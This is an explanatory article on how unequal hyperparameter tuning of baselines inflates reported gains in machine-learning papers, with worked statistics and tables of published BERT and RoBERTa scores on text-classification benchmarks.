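# Under-tuned baselines in machine-learning papers: how weak hyperparameter search can make a new method appear to beat a strong model

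## What is an under-tuned baseline?

A baseline is the existing model or method that researchers compare a new one against. It is under-tuned when a reasonable search of its hyperparameters would have produced a better score than the one reported. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training starts, such as how far each training step should move the model. A bad choice can make an excellent model perform like a mediocre one. If researchers tune the new method thoroughly but barely tune the baseline, some or all of the new method's reported lead may come from the extra tuning.

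In *Use Proper Baselines!* (2018), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter described a conversation with a fairly new PhD student at Aberdeen. The student's algorithm did slightly better than a published result and hugely better than baselines he had implemented himself. When Reiter asked about tuning, he learned that the student had carefully tuned his own algorithm but none of the baselines. Tuning may not explain the whole gap, because some of these baselines barely beat the trivial rule of always choosing the most common answer, and Reiter also suspected faulty implementations. Still, unequal tuning would produce this pattern of a small lead over someone else's published result and a huge lead over one's own untuned baselines.

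Machine-learning researchers judge new methods mostly by comparisons of this kind. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of 107 survey papers on evaluation, Liao, Taori and colleagues describe the usual procedure: train the new method, score it on examples kept out of training, and compare the score with those of earlier methods. The dataset and the scoring rule together make up the benchmark. If the new score is higher, the method counts as an advance. Liao and colleagues add that baselines are "often not tuned as carefully" as the new method, which inflates the apparent gain.

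A little arithmetic shows where the inflation sits. Write N for the new method's score, B for the baseline's score as printed, and B* for the baseline's score after a proper search. The reported margin is N − B and the retuned margin is N − B*, so that

N − B = (N − B*) + (B* − B).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new method scores 90.0, the printed baseline 88.0 and the retuned baseline 89.5. The reported margin is 2.0 points, of which 1.5 came from neglecting the baseline. (This takes N as given. The new method may have better settings waiting to be found as well, in which case the true gap could be larger again.)

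### Training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training shows the network a batch of examples, measures its error with a formula called the loss, and works out in which direction each weight should move to reduce that loss. In the simplest version the update is

w ← w − ηg,

where w is the weights, g the gradient of the loss (the direction of steepest increase) and η the learning rate. If η is too small, the network has barely learned anything when training ends. If it is too large, the weights overshoot and the loss may never settle.

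The number of updates depends on two more hyperparameters. The batch size is the number of examples used for each update, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. With 8,500 examples, a batch size of 32 and three epochs, the network gets about 800 updates. Researchers may also set dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), weight decay (steadily shrinking the weights towards zero) and warm-up (gradually raising the learning rate at the start).

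Much of the published evidence on tuning in text classification concerns BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). They first pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, training it, among other things, to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative.

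To turn BERT into a classifier, Devlin and colleagues put one extra layer on top. BERT attaches a special marker to the start of every text and, in the smaller of its two main versions, produces a vector of 768 numbers at that position. The extra layer multiplies this vector by a table of K × 768 weights, where K is the number of possible labels, and converts the K results into probabilities. For two labels, that makes 1,536 new weights added to roughly 110 million pretrained ones. Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* that the new weights start from random values. Fine-tuning then adjusts the new and pretrained weights together, so the learning rate must be high enough to train the new layer from scratch but low enough not to damage the pretrained weights. The same procedure applies to RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later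 models of the same type.

Papers in this area often test such models on GLUE, a set of nine English sentence-understanding tasks (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). The tasks range from 634 to about 393,000 training examples. Researchers upload their model's answers to a website, which scores them against mostly private test labels and averages the results across tasks.

Tuning, or hyperparameter search, means choosing the settings used to train a model, whereas fine-tuning here means a way of training the model itself. Papers do not always distinguish the two terms. For example, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), a study of recommender systems, uses "not properly fine-tuned" to criticize baselines whose settings nobody searched.

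### How a search works

A researcher who tunes a model needs three separate sets of data. The training set adjusts the weights. The validation set (or development set) serves to compare models trained under different settings. The test set stays untouched until the choice is final and supplies the score for the paper. Liu and Wang (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameter Optimization for Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models*, write the search as

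c* = argmax f(c, D_train, D_val), over all c in S.

Here c is a configuration, which sets one value for every hyperparameter, S is the search space of permitted configurations, and f is the validation score after training under c. Each time a configuration is trained and scored counts as one trial. The tuning budget is the number of trials allowed, or the computing time they may use.

In a grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each setting and tries every combination. Devlin and colleagues recommended batch sizes of 16 and 32, learning rates of 0.00005, 0.00003 and 0.00002, and two, three or four epochs, which gives 18 combinations. For their own GLUE results, they tried only four learning rates on each task, with the batch size fixed at 32 and the epochs at three. They reported that the best values depend on the task, and that the choice matters much more for small datasets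 than for those with 100,000 examples or more.

Random search instead draws each configuration at random from ranges of values. Liu and Wang compared it with grid search on GLUE, giving both the same running time. For RoBERTa, their grid had six points (three learning rates and two batch sizes), while random search could also vary warm-up, dropout and weight decay. For ELECTRA, another BERT-style model, the grid had only three points. Grid search scored higher on RTE, a small task about whether one sentence follows from another, by 76.8 to 75.6 on the test set. Random search scored higher on CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, by 63.0 to 58.5. A few trials are therefore weak evidence of how good a model is, whether the researcher uses grid search or random search.

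Their results also show why the test set has to be separate from the validation set. On the paraphrase task MRPC, random search found settings that happened to suit the validation examples, so ELECTRA's validation accuracy rose from 89.2 to 90.4 while its test accuracy fell from 87.9 to 87.5.

Two runs with the same settings can differ because of the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. For BERT, these include the order of the examples and the starting values of the new layer. Devlin and colleagues found that the larger version of BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the run with the best validation score. Keeping the best of several seeds is a kind of search, and it gives a method an advantage over one that was run only once.

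### The forms that under-tuning takes

The simplest way to under-tune a baseline is to leave it at its default settings. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema et al., 2019) reports several cases of this in work on neural recommender systems, which predict what a user will want to watch or buy. NeuRec's developers tuned their own system by grid search but ran two competing neural models in their "default" configuration. The CoupledCF paper also reports default settings for some of its baselines.

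A related habit is taking settings from an earlier paper. The developers of MCRec, also a recommender, used the values in their baselines' original papers, although they were testing on different data. Reiter warns that a researcher who moves a good algorithm to a new dataset has to retune it there. *Transfer Fine-Tuning* (2019), a study of an extra training stage for BERT, took a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 3e-5 and four epochs from the recommended list, and kept them the same across all tasks and models "for fair comparison". A shared learning rate can favour one model even though it treats them all alike, because different models may need different rates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says each algorithm should get "a comparable opportunity to perform well", which need not mean the same hyperparameters.

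A baseline can also be under-tuned because the search covered the wrong range. If the best learning rate lies outside that range, more trials within it won't find it. One warning sign is a winning value at the edge of the range, and Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, note that it takes experience to know when to extend the boundary and when to refine the grid inside it. Sometimes a hyperparameter is fixed at a single value. The developers of the recommender ConvNCF gave every baseline an embedding size of 64 (the length of the vector that stands for each user or item), though Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues argue that this needs tuning for each algorithm and each dataset. The developers of NCF, a much-cited neural recommender, varied only the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour baseline.

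A baseline can also be under-tuned because it gets fewer trials than the new method. Devlin and colleagues disclosed a mild case in the paper that introduced BERT. They chose BERT's learning rate separately for each task, while OpenAI's GPT, the model they most wanted to compare it with, had used 5e-5 for every task. They ran further experiments to separate the effect of BERT's design from such differences, and attributed most of the gain to the design.

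Training may also stop too early. This happens easily when every model gets the same number of hours, because a slow model completes fewer epochs and may still be improving when time runs out. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), a paper on networks for physical simulation, therefore recommends that researchers who cap training time report the number of epochs or steps, why training ended, and preferably the validation scores recorded during training.

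Finally, a researcher may copy a weak score from an earlier table instead of running the baseline. Copying is not wrong in itself, and Reiter recommends comparison with the best published result for a standard dataset. But published scores can differ even for the same method. On MovieLens 10M, a benchmark of film ratings, Rendle and colleagues found an error of 0.8256 reported for a method called RSVD and 0.803 for one called Biased MF. The two are essentially the same method, so the gap had to come from how people had set it up, and a new method compared only with the higher error would have a weaker baseline to beat.

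Weak scores of this sort are common in at least one field. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on learning from networks of linked data. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method had a score significantly below one already reported for it elsewhere when the paper appeared. This measure counts papers generously, since one weak entry in a large table is enough, and some of the better scores may come from a different evaluation protocol. It also doesn't measure how often poor tuning caused the weak scores.

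### Other faults that produce false wins

Under-tuning is easy to confuse with choosing a weak baseline model. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* distinguishes baselines that are generally too weak for the task from baselines whose hyperparameters nobody searched properly. More tuning fixes only the second problem, because even a perfectly tuned model from ten years ago is a weak baseline if a better one exists.

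A new method may also win because it has more data or more parameters. Liao and colleagues describe this in metric learning, where a network learns to place similar items close together. Much of the apparent progress came from building newer methods on stronger underlying networks, and some of the rest came from unequal tuning budgets. The remedy here is to give both methods the same resources.

A scoring error can also make a reported number wrong when the settings are fine, as happened with a text classifier built on the gzip compression program. Even legitimate differences in scoring can be larger than the gap between two methods. In machine translation, differences in how researchers compute the standard BLEU score can shift it by up to 1.8 points. Liao and colleagues compare this with a gap of 0.14 between the top two systems on one dataset.

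Choosing settings on the test set is a separate fault. It inflates a score, whereas under-tuning lowers the baseline's score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) report in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that the effect is real but often small. Both faults can occur in one paper. NCF's developers tuned only one setting of their nearest-neighbour baseline and also chose the number of training epochs by looking at test scores.

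### Why it needs no bad faith

A baseline can be under-tuned without anyone cheating. Researchers have usually spent months finding out what their own method needs, but they may know the baseline only as downloaded code. Rendle and colleagues point to steps that an experienced user takes without thinking, such as centring the data, shuffling it, or stopping training at the right moment, but that an outsider may never think to include in a search. The usual safeguards do not reveal the problem either. A small standard deviation over repeated runs shows that a setup gives stable results, but a badly tuned setup can also be very stable.

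Long training times can also lead to under-tuned baselines. Devlin and colleagues could fine-tune BERT in an hour or less on a single Google processor, so they could easily try 18 combinations. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues needed almost five days to train one neural recommender once on a dataset of a million ratings. Many groups cannot thoroughly tune a baseline that takes so long to train. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also suspect confirmation bias. A researcher who expects the new method to win has more reason to investigate a low score for that method than a low score for the baseline. Reiter suggests having someone else implement and tune the baselines.

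Reviewers can do little to correct for weak tuning, because a results table gives them almost no way to judge how well a baseline was tuned. Researchers also have little incentive to tune baselines thoroughly unless asked. In the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, entrants benefited from any improvement, including a better run of an old method, and the scores for simple methods eventually became reliable. Rendle and colleagues observe that in academic publishing, a good result from an old method usually does not count as a publishable contribution.

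## How can unequal tuning create a lead between two equally good methods?

Two equally good methods can score points apart in a results table because one had more tuning trials. Papers report the best score a search found, and the best of 20 scores is usually higher than a single score. A gap can also appear when both methods use the same setting, such as one learning rate, and it happens to suit only one of them. Fairly simple arithmetic gives the size of both effects.

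### The best of many trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived a formula for the best validation score that a random search reaches on average. Let V be the validation score of one random configuration. The best of n scores is at most v only when all n scores are at most v. Random search draws every configuration independently, so this happens with probability P(V ≤ v)^n. Subtracting P(V < v)^n, the probability that all n scores fall below v, leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore

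E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n], summed over all scores v.

A researcher who has already run N trials can estimate P(V ≤ v) without further training, as the share of those N scores that are no higher than v. If the scores are all different, the k-th lowest gets a weight of [k^n − (k − 1)^n] / N^n.

Dodge and colleagues applied the formula to two classifiers that sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. One was logistic regression, a simple model that used word counts, and the other was a convolutional neural network (CNN). They ran 50 trials for each and printed five of the accuracies. These were 31.1, 32.0, 38.8, 39.5 and 39.8 for logistic regression, and 26.1, 26.4, 36.1, 38.9 and 40.5 for the CNN. If these five were the whole sample, a single trial would average 36.2 for logistic regression and 33.6 for the CNN. For the best of two trials, the weights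 are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, which gives 38.2 and 36.9. For the best of five, the CNN leads by 39.7 to 39.6. In the full set of 50 scores, the CNN also starts behind and overtakes logistic regression at about ten trials.

Suppose the two methods are equally good, and every trial of either one produces a validation score from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, a single trial scores at the mean, the best of five trials scores 1.16 points above it, the best of 20 scores 1.87 above it, and the best of 50 scores 2.25 above it. The difference between any two of these figures is the average lead that unequal budgets produce.

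| Baseline trials | New method's trials | Expected validation lead | Chance that the new method scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.87 points | 95% |
| 5 | 50 | 1.09 points | 91% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.38 points | 71% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 50% |

You can work out the last column by counting. When 21 scores come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the method with 20 of them has a 20 in 21 chance of winning.

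The lead grows fastest when the baseline has very few trials. Going from one trial to 20 adds 1.87 points to the expected best score, while going from 20 to 50 adds only 0.38. The lead also grows in proportion to the spread of the scores, so it is largest for models that are sensitive to their settings. If the standard deviation were 0.2 points, 20 trials against one would give a lead of 0.37. The normal distribution exaggerates what very large searches can achieve, because it has no upper limit and a real model's score does.

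A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be useful if the model with the smaller budget wins. Dodge and colleagues point out that more tuning for that model would not reverse the result. If the model with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the model, the budget or both.

### Tuning curves

Dodge and colleagues recommend that papers plot the expected best score against the number of trials. This plot, called the tuning curve, starts at the average score of one trial and rises more and more slowly towards the best score in the sample. The horizontal axis can show computing time instead, which matters when one model takes much longer to train than another.

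One experiment compared a sentiment classifier's results using plain word vectors, vectors from an earlier pretrained language model called ELMo, and vectors from ELMo with fine-tuning. With less than two hours of computing, the plain word vectors did best. Between about six hours and a day, ELMo without fine-tuning did best, and with ten days, the fine-tuned version did. An earlier paper had concluded that ELMo works better without fine-tuning, but in this experiment that was true only for the middle range of computing budgets.

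A tuning curve can also give a rough idea of how much tuning lies behind a published score. The paper that introduced SciTail, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, reported that its new model, DGEM, beat three existing ones. Dodge and colleagues searched all four models and noted how many trials each needed to reach its published accuracy. The simplest baseline, which measures word overlap, needed about two, and DGEM needed about 20. With larger budgets, all four models did substantially better than their published scores, and the best model changed with the budget. The SciTail paper did not report its search ranges, so these estimates depend on the ranges Dodge and colleagues chose. The estimates still suggest that the baselines were tuned too little.

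Researchers have since argued about how best to estimate the curve. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original estimate is too low on average for any budget above one trial. The formula models the search as n draws with replacement from the sampled scores, so it can draw one score twice and miss the best one. Five draws from the five CNN scores above miss the 40.5 about a third of the time. Tang and colleagues' alternative averages the best score from each set of n different scores. For the CNN it gives 40.5 at five trials instead of 39.7, and the CNN overtakes logistic regression at four trials instead of five.

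The bias can reverse a ranking. Tang and colleagues simulated searches for two document classifiers, a simple network (MLP) and a recurrent one (LSTM), using distributions fitted to real results. With samples of 25 trials, the average estimate for budgets of 20 to 25 put the MLP ahead, although the LSTM was better. At a budget of 20 trials, 95% confidence intervals from the bootstrap, a standard method that resamples the observed scores, contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

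However, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compared three estimators and found that the unbiased one varied most from sample to sample and picked the wrong model more often than the original, biased one. The paper recommends the original because it had the lowest mean squared error.

The number of trials probably matters more than the choice of estimator. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took different samples of 25 trials from the same MLP and LSTM searches. The samples led to opposite conclusions about whether the LSTM ever beats the MLP, while the estimators differed little in comparison. They therefore developed confidence bands that contain the whole true curve with a stated probability. They compared DeBERTaV3 with its predecessor, DeBERTa, using 48 trials each, and the 80% confidence bands gave what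 they call strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 is better at every budget.

### How much of the lead reaches the test set

The leads in the table above are validation leads, and part of a validation lead is luck. A configuration can come first because its settings are good or because the validation examples and the random seed happened to favour it. On 400 validation examples, for instance, a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2 points. (Configurations scored on the same examples share some of this error, which cancels when a researcher compares them.)

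Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much of the advantage lasts. Let s² be the variance that comes from real differences between configurations and e² the variance that comes from noise. If both are normal and independent, then on average

lasting advantage = [s² / (s² + e²)] × measured advantage.

If half the variance in scores is real and half is noise, half the lead remains on new data. The 1.87-point lead from 20 trials against one shrinks to about 0.93 points, and the 1.09-point lead from 50 trials against five shrinks to about 0.54.

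A clean test set thus removes only the part of the lead that came from luck, so it does not correct for unequal tuning. The other 0.93 points are real, in that the chosen configuration would do better on new examples. But they came from the search, and the baseline would have gained as much from 20 trials of its own.

Hu and Tang checked the formula on a related problem, in which language models rewrote their own instructions and a search kept the best rewrite. They scored each rewrite on a small selection set and again on separate examples. With only 16 examples in the selection set, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured advantage over the other rewrites remained on the separate examples. Across nine setups, the formula's prediction of this fraction differed from the observed value by 0.064 on average.

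Scores vary less by chance on larger evaluation sets. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, retrained eight configurations of an image classifier 128 times each on the large ImageNet dataset. With reasonable settings, the error rate had a standard deviation of only about 0.12 percentage points between runs. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) finds that the choice of hyperparameters matters more than the seed for algorithms that learn to act in control tasks. In cases like these, more than half of a lead from extra tuning could remain on the test set.

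The same experiments show that a search can find good settings well before it ranks the algorithms reliably. In the continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 of 200 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. The order was reversed in the discrete-control tasks, where the ranking settled within about 10 to 25 trials while the best scores were still improving.

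### One learning rate for two methods

An example shows how large a lead a shared learning rate can create. Suppose that methods A and B both reach 80% accuracy at their best. A peaks at a learning rate of 2e-5 (0.00002) and B at 2e-4, ten times higher. Each loses 3 points times the squared distance from its own peak, measured in powers of ten:

accuracy = 80 − 3 × (log₁₀ η − log₁₀ η*)²,

where η is the learning rate used and η* the method's best one.

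| Shared learning rate | Method A | Method B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 80.0 | 77.0 | A by 3.0 |
| 5e-5 | 79.5 | 78.9 | A by 0.6 |
| 6.3e-5 | 79.25 | 79.25 | tie |
| 1e-4 | 78.5 | 79.7 | B by 1.2 |
| 2e-4 | 77.0 | 80.0 | B by 3.0 |

The reported winner depends only on who chose the learning rate. If A's developers tune the learning rate for A and then run B at the same rate, they will report that A leads by 3 points, while B's developers will report a 3-point lead for B if they follow the same procedure.

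A shared grid can cause the same problem even when both methods get the same number of trials. If a researcher tries BERT's three recommended learning rates (2e-5, 3e-5 and 5e-5) for both methods and keeps the best result for each, A scores 80.0 and B scores only 78.9 because B's best rate lies outside the grid. Measurements on variants of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources, have shown that the best learning rate differs between real methods too.

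The quadratic curve in this example is a reasonable approximation near the peak. Lourie and colleagues ran three random searches of 1,024 configurations each, one for a small language model, one for DeBERTaV3 and one for an image classifier. Near the best settings, the scores fitted a quadratic surface plus normally distributed seed noise. This region covered 44%, 57% and 34% of the scores in the three searches. Farther from the best settings, the shape is less regular, and a learning rate ten times too high may lower the score by more than the 3 points assumed here.

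Their theory also explains why equal trials over suitable ranges can still favour one method. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which uses the same theory, treats a model's best attainable score and the difficulty of tuning it as separate properties. The difficulty depends largely on the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of directions in which a change of settings affects the score near the peak. Write γ for this number and L for the largest loss in the search range. Without seed noise, the median shortfall after n trials is

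L × (1 − 2^(−1/n))^(2/γ).

With L = 3 points and ten trials, a method with one effective hyperparameter ends up about 0.01 points below its best score. A method with four ends up 0.78 points below its best and is still 0.35 points below after 50 trials. Two methods with the same best score would therefore appear to differ after an equal search. Someone with little computing power may reasonably prefer the method that is easier to tune, but its lead would not show that its best score is higher.

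Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule can make a comparison fair, because models have different search spaces and researchers already know which ranges work for some familiar models. There may be no way to count that experience as part of the tuning budget.

### The winner's curse

In an auction where nobody knows an item's true value, the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated it most. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it affects any choice of the highest among noisy estimates. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study it in adaptive benchmarking, where developers use benchmark questions to search for a better prompt or program. If developers report the winner's score on the same questions they used to select it, the score is too high on average.

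Zhang and colleagues simulated two systems with the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, on a benchmark of 500 questions. One system always got three tries, and the other got between three and 50. The reported score was too high by an average of 1.5 points with three tries and 4.0 points with 50. With 50 tries against three, the system with more tries won in 94.0% of the simulations. This is close to the expected 94.3%, since each of the 53 scores was equally likely to be the highest and 50 of them belonged to that system. Every configuration was equally good, so the whole lead was noise and would vanish on new questions.

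In a second version, each system had its own random set of questions. The system with more tries won 70.7% of the time with 20 tries against five, and 87.6% with 100 against five. If every try were equally likely to score highest, it would have won about 80% and 95% of the time. The rates were probably lower because an easy or hard set of questions raises or lowers all of a system's scores together, and extra tries cannot change that.

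The inflation can be much smaller in practice than theory suggests. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) uses records of automated searches for models and settings on 58 classification datasets. It compares the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that would have been chosen on validation data. The gap was 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 with 80, although many searches ended before reaching 80. A common theoretical bound, the noise's standard deviation times √(2 ln K) for K candidates, gave 1.30 points. Part of the mismatch arises because the bound is too high even for independent candidates. Hu and Tang note that for four such candidates √(2 ln K) is 1.67, while the correct value is 1.03. Some of the rest is probably due to candidates making similar errors.

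Inflated scores also matter less for rankings when every method benefits equally. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and chose settings separately on the validation set and on the test set. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, both choices gave the same test score in 48.3% of the runs, nearly always because they picked the same configuration. On the paraphrase task MRPC, this happened in only 12.9% of the runs. But the models' ranking hardly changed when all were tuned on the same data. An unequal search inflates one method's score more than another's, which can change the ranking.

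The curse also affects the selection of the top model on a leaderboard. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points for the two tied leaders. The record there rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. These estimates cover only luck in the choice of tasks, so any advantage from unequal tuning would be additional.

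### Incentives and selective publication

A researcher who wants to publish a new method has an incentive to use most of the tuning runs on it, say 20 out of 21. Another trial can never lower the best validation score found so far, so an extra trial for the new method can only widen its validation lead or leave it unchanged. An extra trial for the baseline takes just as much computing time and can only narrow that lead or leave it unchanged.

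Developers tune a new method whenever they try a setting and keep what helps, although this may not look like tuning. Dodge and colleagues estimated that random search would need about 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, to match the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model. BiDAF's developers had not reported how they chose their settings, and Dodge and colleagues suspect a mixture of prior intuition and extensive tuning. Such omissions are common. In a random sample of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

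Selective publication adds to the problem because papers are easier to publish when the new method wins. Suppose many teams each invent a method exactly as good as the baseline and run both once, with the same standard deviation of 1 point as before. Half of the teams will find that their method scores higher. If only those teams publish, the average published lead will be 1.13 points, even though every team tuned fairly.

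Some worse methods will also be reported as improvements. Hu and Tang calculate that a change that lowers the true score by exactly one standard error has about a 16% chance of appearing to be an improvement, and that when it does, the measured gain averages about half a standard error. Unequal tuning makes such lucky results much more common. If the new method gets 20 trials and the baseline gets one, 95% of teams with an equally good method would have a validation lead to report.

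## How much do published BERT scores on the same dataset differ?

On one dataset of medical abstracts, published accuracies for the same version of BERT range from 60.46% to 73.54%. A new classifier that scores 71.82% on this dataset beats BERT by 11 points if its developers report the lowest BERT score, but loses by almost 2 points if they report the highest. Scherp and colleagues collected such scores for the 2026 version of their text classification survey and added their own runs at different learning rates.

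### The five datasets

The survey's comparison uses five English datasets that appear in many papers on text classification. Each text has exactly one correct label, and the score is accuracy, the percentage of test texts that a model labels correctly.

20ng contains posts from 20 internet newsgroups, and the model has to predict which one each post came from. R8 and R52 contain Reuters news stories from 1987, sorted into 8 and 52 topics. Ohsumed contains abstracts from the medical database MEDLINE, sorted into 23 disease categories. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The average lengths below come from *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification* (Galke and Scherp, 2021).

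| Dataset | Training texts | Test texts | Labels | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20ng | 11,314 | 7,532 | 20 | 551 |
| R8 | 5,485 | 2,189 | 8 | 119 |
| R52 | 6,532 | 2,568 | 52 | 126 |
| ohsumed | 3,357 | 4,043 | 23 | 285 |
| MR | 7,108 | 3,554 | 2 | 25 |

Scherp and colleagues kept only papers that used this standard train/test split. Any two BERT scores for ohsumed therefore come from the same 4,043 abstracts, so they cannot differ because one test set was easier. The 13-point gap amounts to about 530 abstracts.

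The standard split has no validation set, so researchers must hold out some of the training texts. In *Text Level Graph Neural Network for Text Classification*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2019) held out a random 10%, which is about 336 abstracts for ohsumed. If a model labels 73% of them correctly, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, which makes it hard to choose between two reasonable learning rates.

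On 20ng, a random validation set is also easier than the test set. The standard split puts older posts in the training set and newer ones in the test set, and the validation set is drawn from the older posts. *BertGCN* (Lin, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports 94.7% on such a validation set for a model that scored 89.5% on the test set.

### The published scores

The survey's table covers BERT-base (the smaller of BERT's two main versions), RoBERTa-base and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT with 40% fewer parameters). Some scores come from papers that used BERT or RoBERTa as a baseline for a new method. Of these methods, BertGCN, ConTextING, STGCN and GLTC use graphs of words or documents, and Chai and colleagues' method learns a description of each label.

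| Model | Learning rate | Source of the score | 20ng | R8 | R52 | ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 5e-5 | Scherp and colleagues | 87.21 | 98.03 | 96.17 | 71.46 | 86.61 |
| BERT-base | 3.5e-5 | Scherp and colleagues | 87.31 | 98.19 | 97.13 | 73.54 | 86.86 |
| BERT-base | 1e-5 | ConTextING paper | 84.54 | 97.26 | 96.26 | 68.74 | 85.88 |
| BERT-base | 1e-5 | BertGCN paper | 85.3 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 70.5 | 85.7 |
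| BERT-base | not given | GLTC paper | – | 96.78 | 91.35 | 60.46 | 76.13 |
| BERT-base | not given | STGCN paper | – | 98.2 | – | – | 85.7 |
| BERT-base | not given | Chai and colleagues | 83.1 | – | – | – | – |
| DistilBERT | 5e-5 | Scherp and colleagues | 86.24 | 97.89 | 95.34 | 69.08 | 85.10 |
| DistilBERT | 4.5e-5 | Scherp and colleagues | 86.90 | 97.93 | 96.89 | 71.65 | 85.11 |
| RoBERTa-base | 4e-5 | Scherp and colleagues | 86.80 | 98.19 | 97.13 | 75.08 | 88.68 |
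| RoBERTa-base | 4e-5 | BertGCN paper | 83.8 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 70.7 | 89.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1e-5 | ConTextING paper | 84.07 | 97.35 | 95.48 | 69.86 | 87.08 |

The highest and lowest published BERT-base scores differ by 1.4 points on R8, 4.2 on 20ng, 5.8 on R52, 10.7 on MR and 13.1 on ohsumed. Without the GLTC paper's scores, the gap shrinks to about 1 point on R8, R52 and MR, and to 4.8 on ohsumed. It stays at 4.2 on 20ng, where the GLTC row has no score.

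Scherp and colleagues' two BERT-base runs show that a moderate change in the learning rate can matter. Accuracy was higher at 3.5e-5 than at 5e-5 by 2.1 points on ohsumed and 1.0 on R52, but by no more than 0.25 on the other three datasets. The settings of the 5e-5 run come from Galke and Scherp, who trained for ten epochs with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. They describe no search for these values.

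Ohsumed has the fewest training texts, so ten epochs at a batch size of 128 give about 260 updates, compared with almost 900 on 20ng. This fits Devlin and colleagues' finding that settings matter more on small datasets. Both papers listed with a learning rate of 1e-5 also report lower ohsumed scores than either of these runs, so a learning rate can probably be too low for this dataset as well as too high.

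DistilBERT's scores changed even more, although the learning rate fell by only a tenth, from 5e-5 to 4.5e-5. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on ohsumed, 1.6 on R52 and 0.7 on 20ng, and barely changed on R8 and MR. Scherp and colleagues attribute these gains to the learning rate, but so small a change seems unlikely to explain all of them. On the curve in the earlier learning-rate example, a 10% error would lower the score by less than 0.01 points. Real curves can be much steeper, but differences between random seeds may also have contributed. They also describe their repeat runs as using "different, most importantly, lower learning rates", so they may have changed other settings too.

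In the table, BERT-base at 3.5e-5 and Scherp and colleagues' own RoBERTa have the same averages on R8 (98.19) and R52 (97.13). This may be chance or a copying error. The two models' ohsumed and MR scores differ, so the largest gaps don't depend on the repeated numbers.

### How GLTC's lead changes with the BERT score

GLTC is an example of how such differences can affect a reported lead. Methods that build one graph from a whole collection of texts make little use of the meaning within each text and have difficulty classifying texts that arrive later. *Integrating information by Kullback–Leibler constraint for text classification* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents GLTC as a way to overcome both weaknesses. One part of GLTC learns from the structure of the whole collection and another from individual texts. During training, an extra loss term keeps the second part close to the first.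 This term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

According to the abstract, GLTC is more accurate than the baseline methods. It scored 98.17 on R8, 95.77 on R52, 71.82 on ohsumed and 80.29 on MR. The next table shows these scores minus different BERT-base scores, so a plus sign means that GLTC leads.

| BERT-base score used as the baseline | R8 | R52 | ohsumed | MR |
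|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTC paper, rate not given | +1.4 | +4.4 | +11.4 | +4.2 |
| ConTextING paper, 1e-5 | +0.9 | −0.5 | +3.1 | −5.6 |
| BertGCN paper, 1e-5 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −5.4 |
| Scherp and colleagues, 5e-5 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −6.3 |
| Scherp and colleagues, 3.5e-5 | 0.0 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −6.6 |

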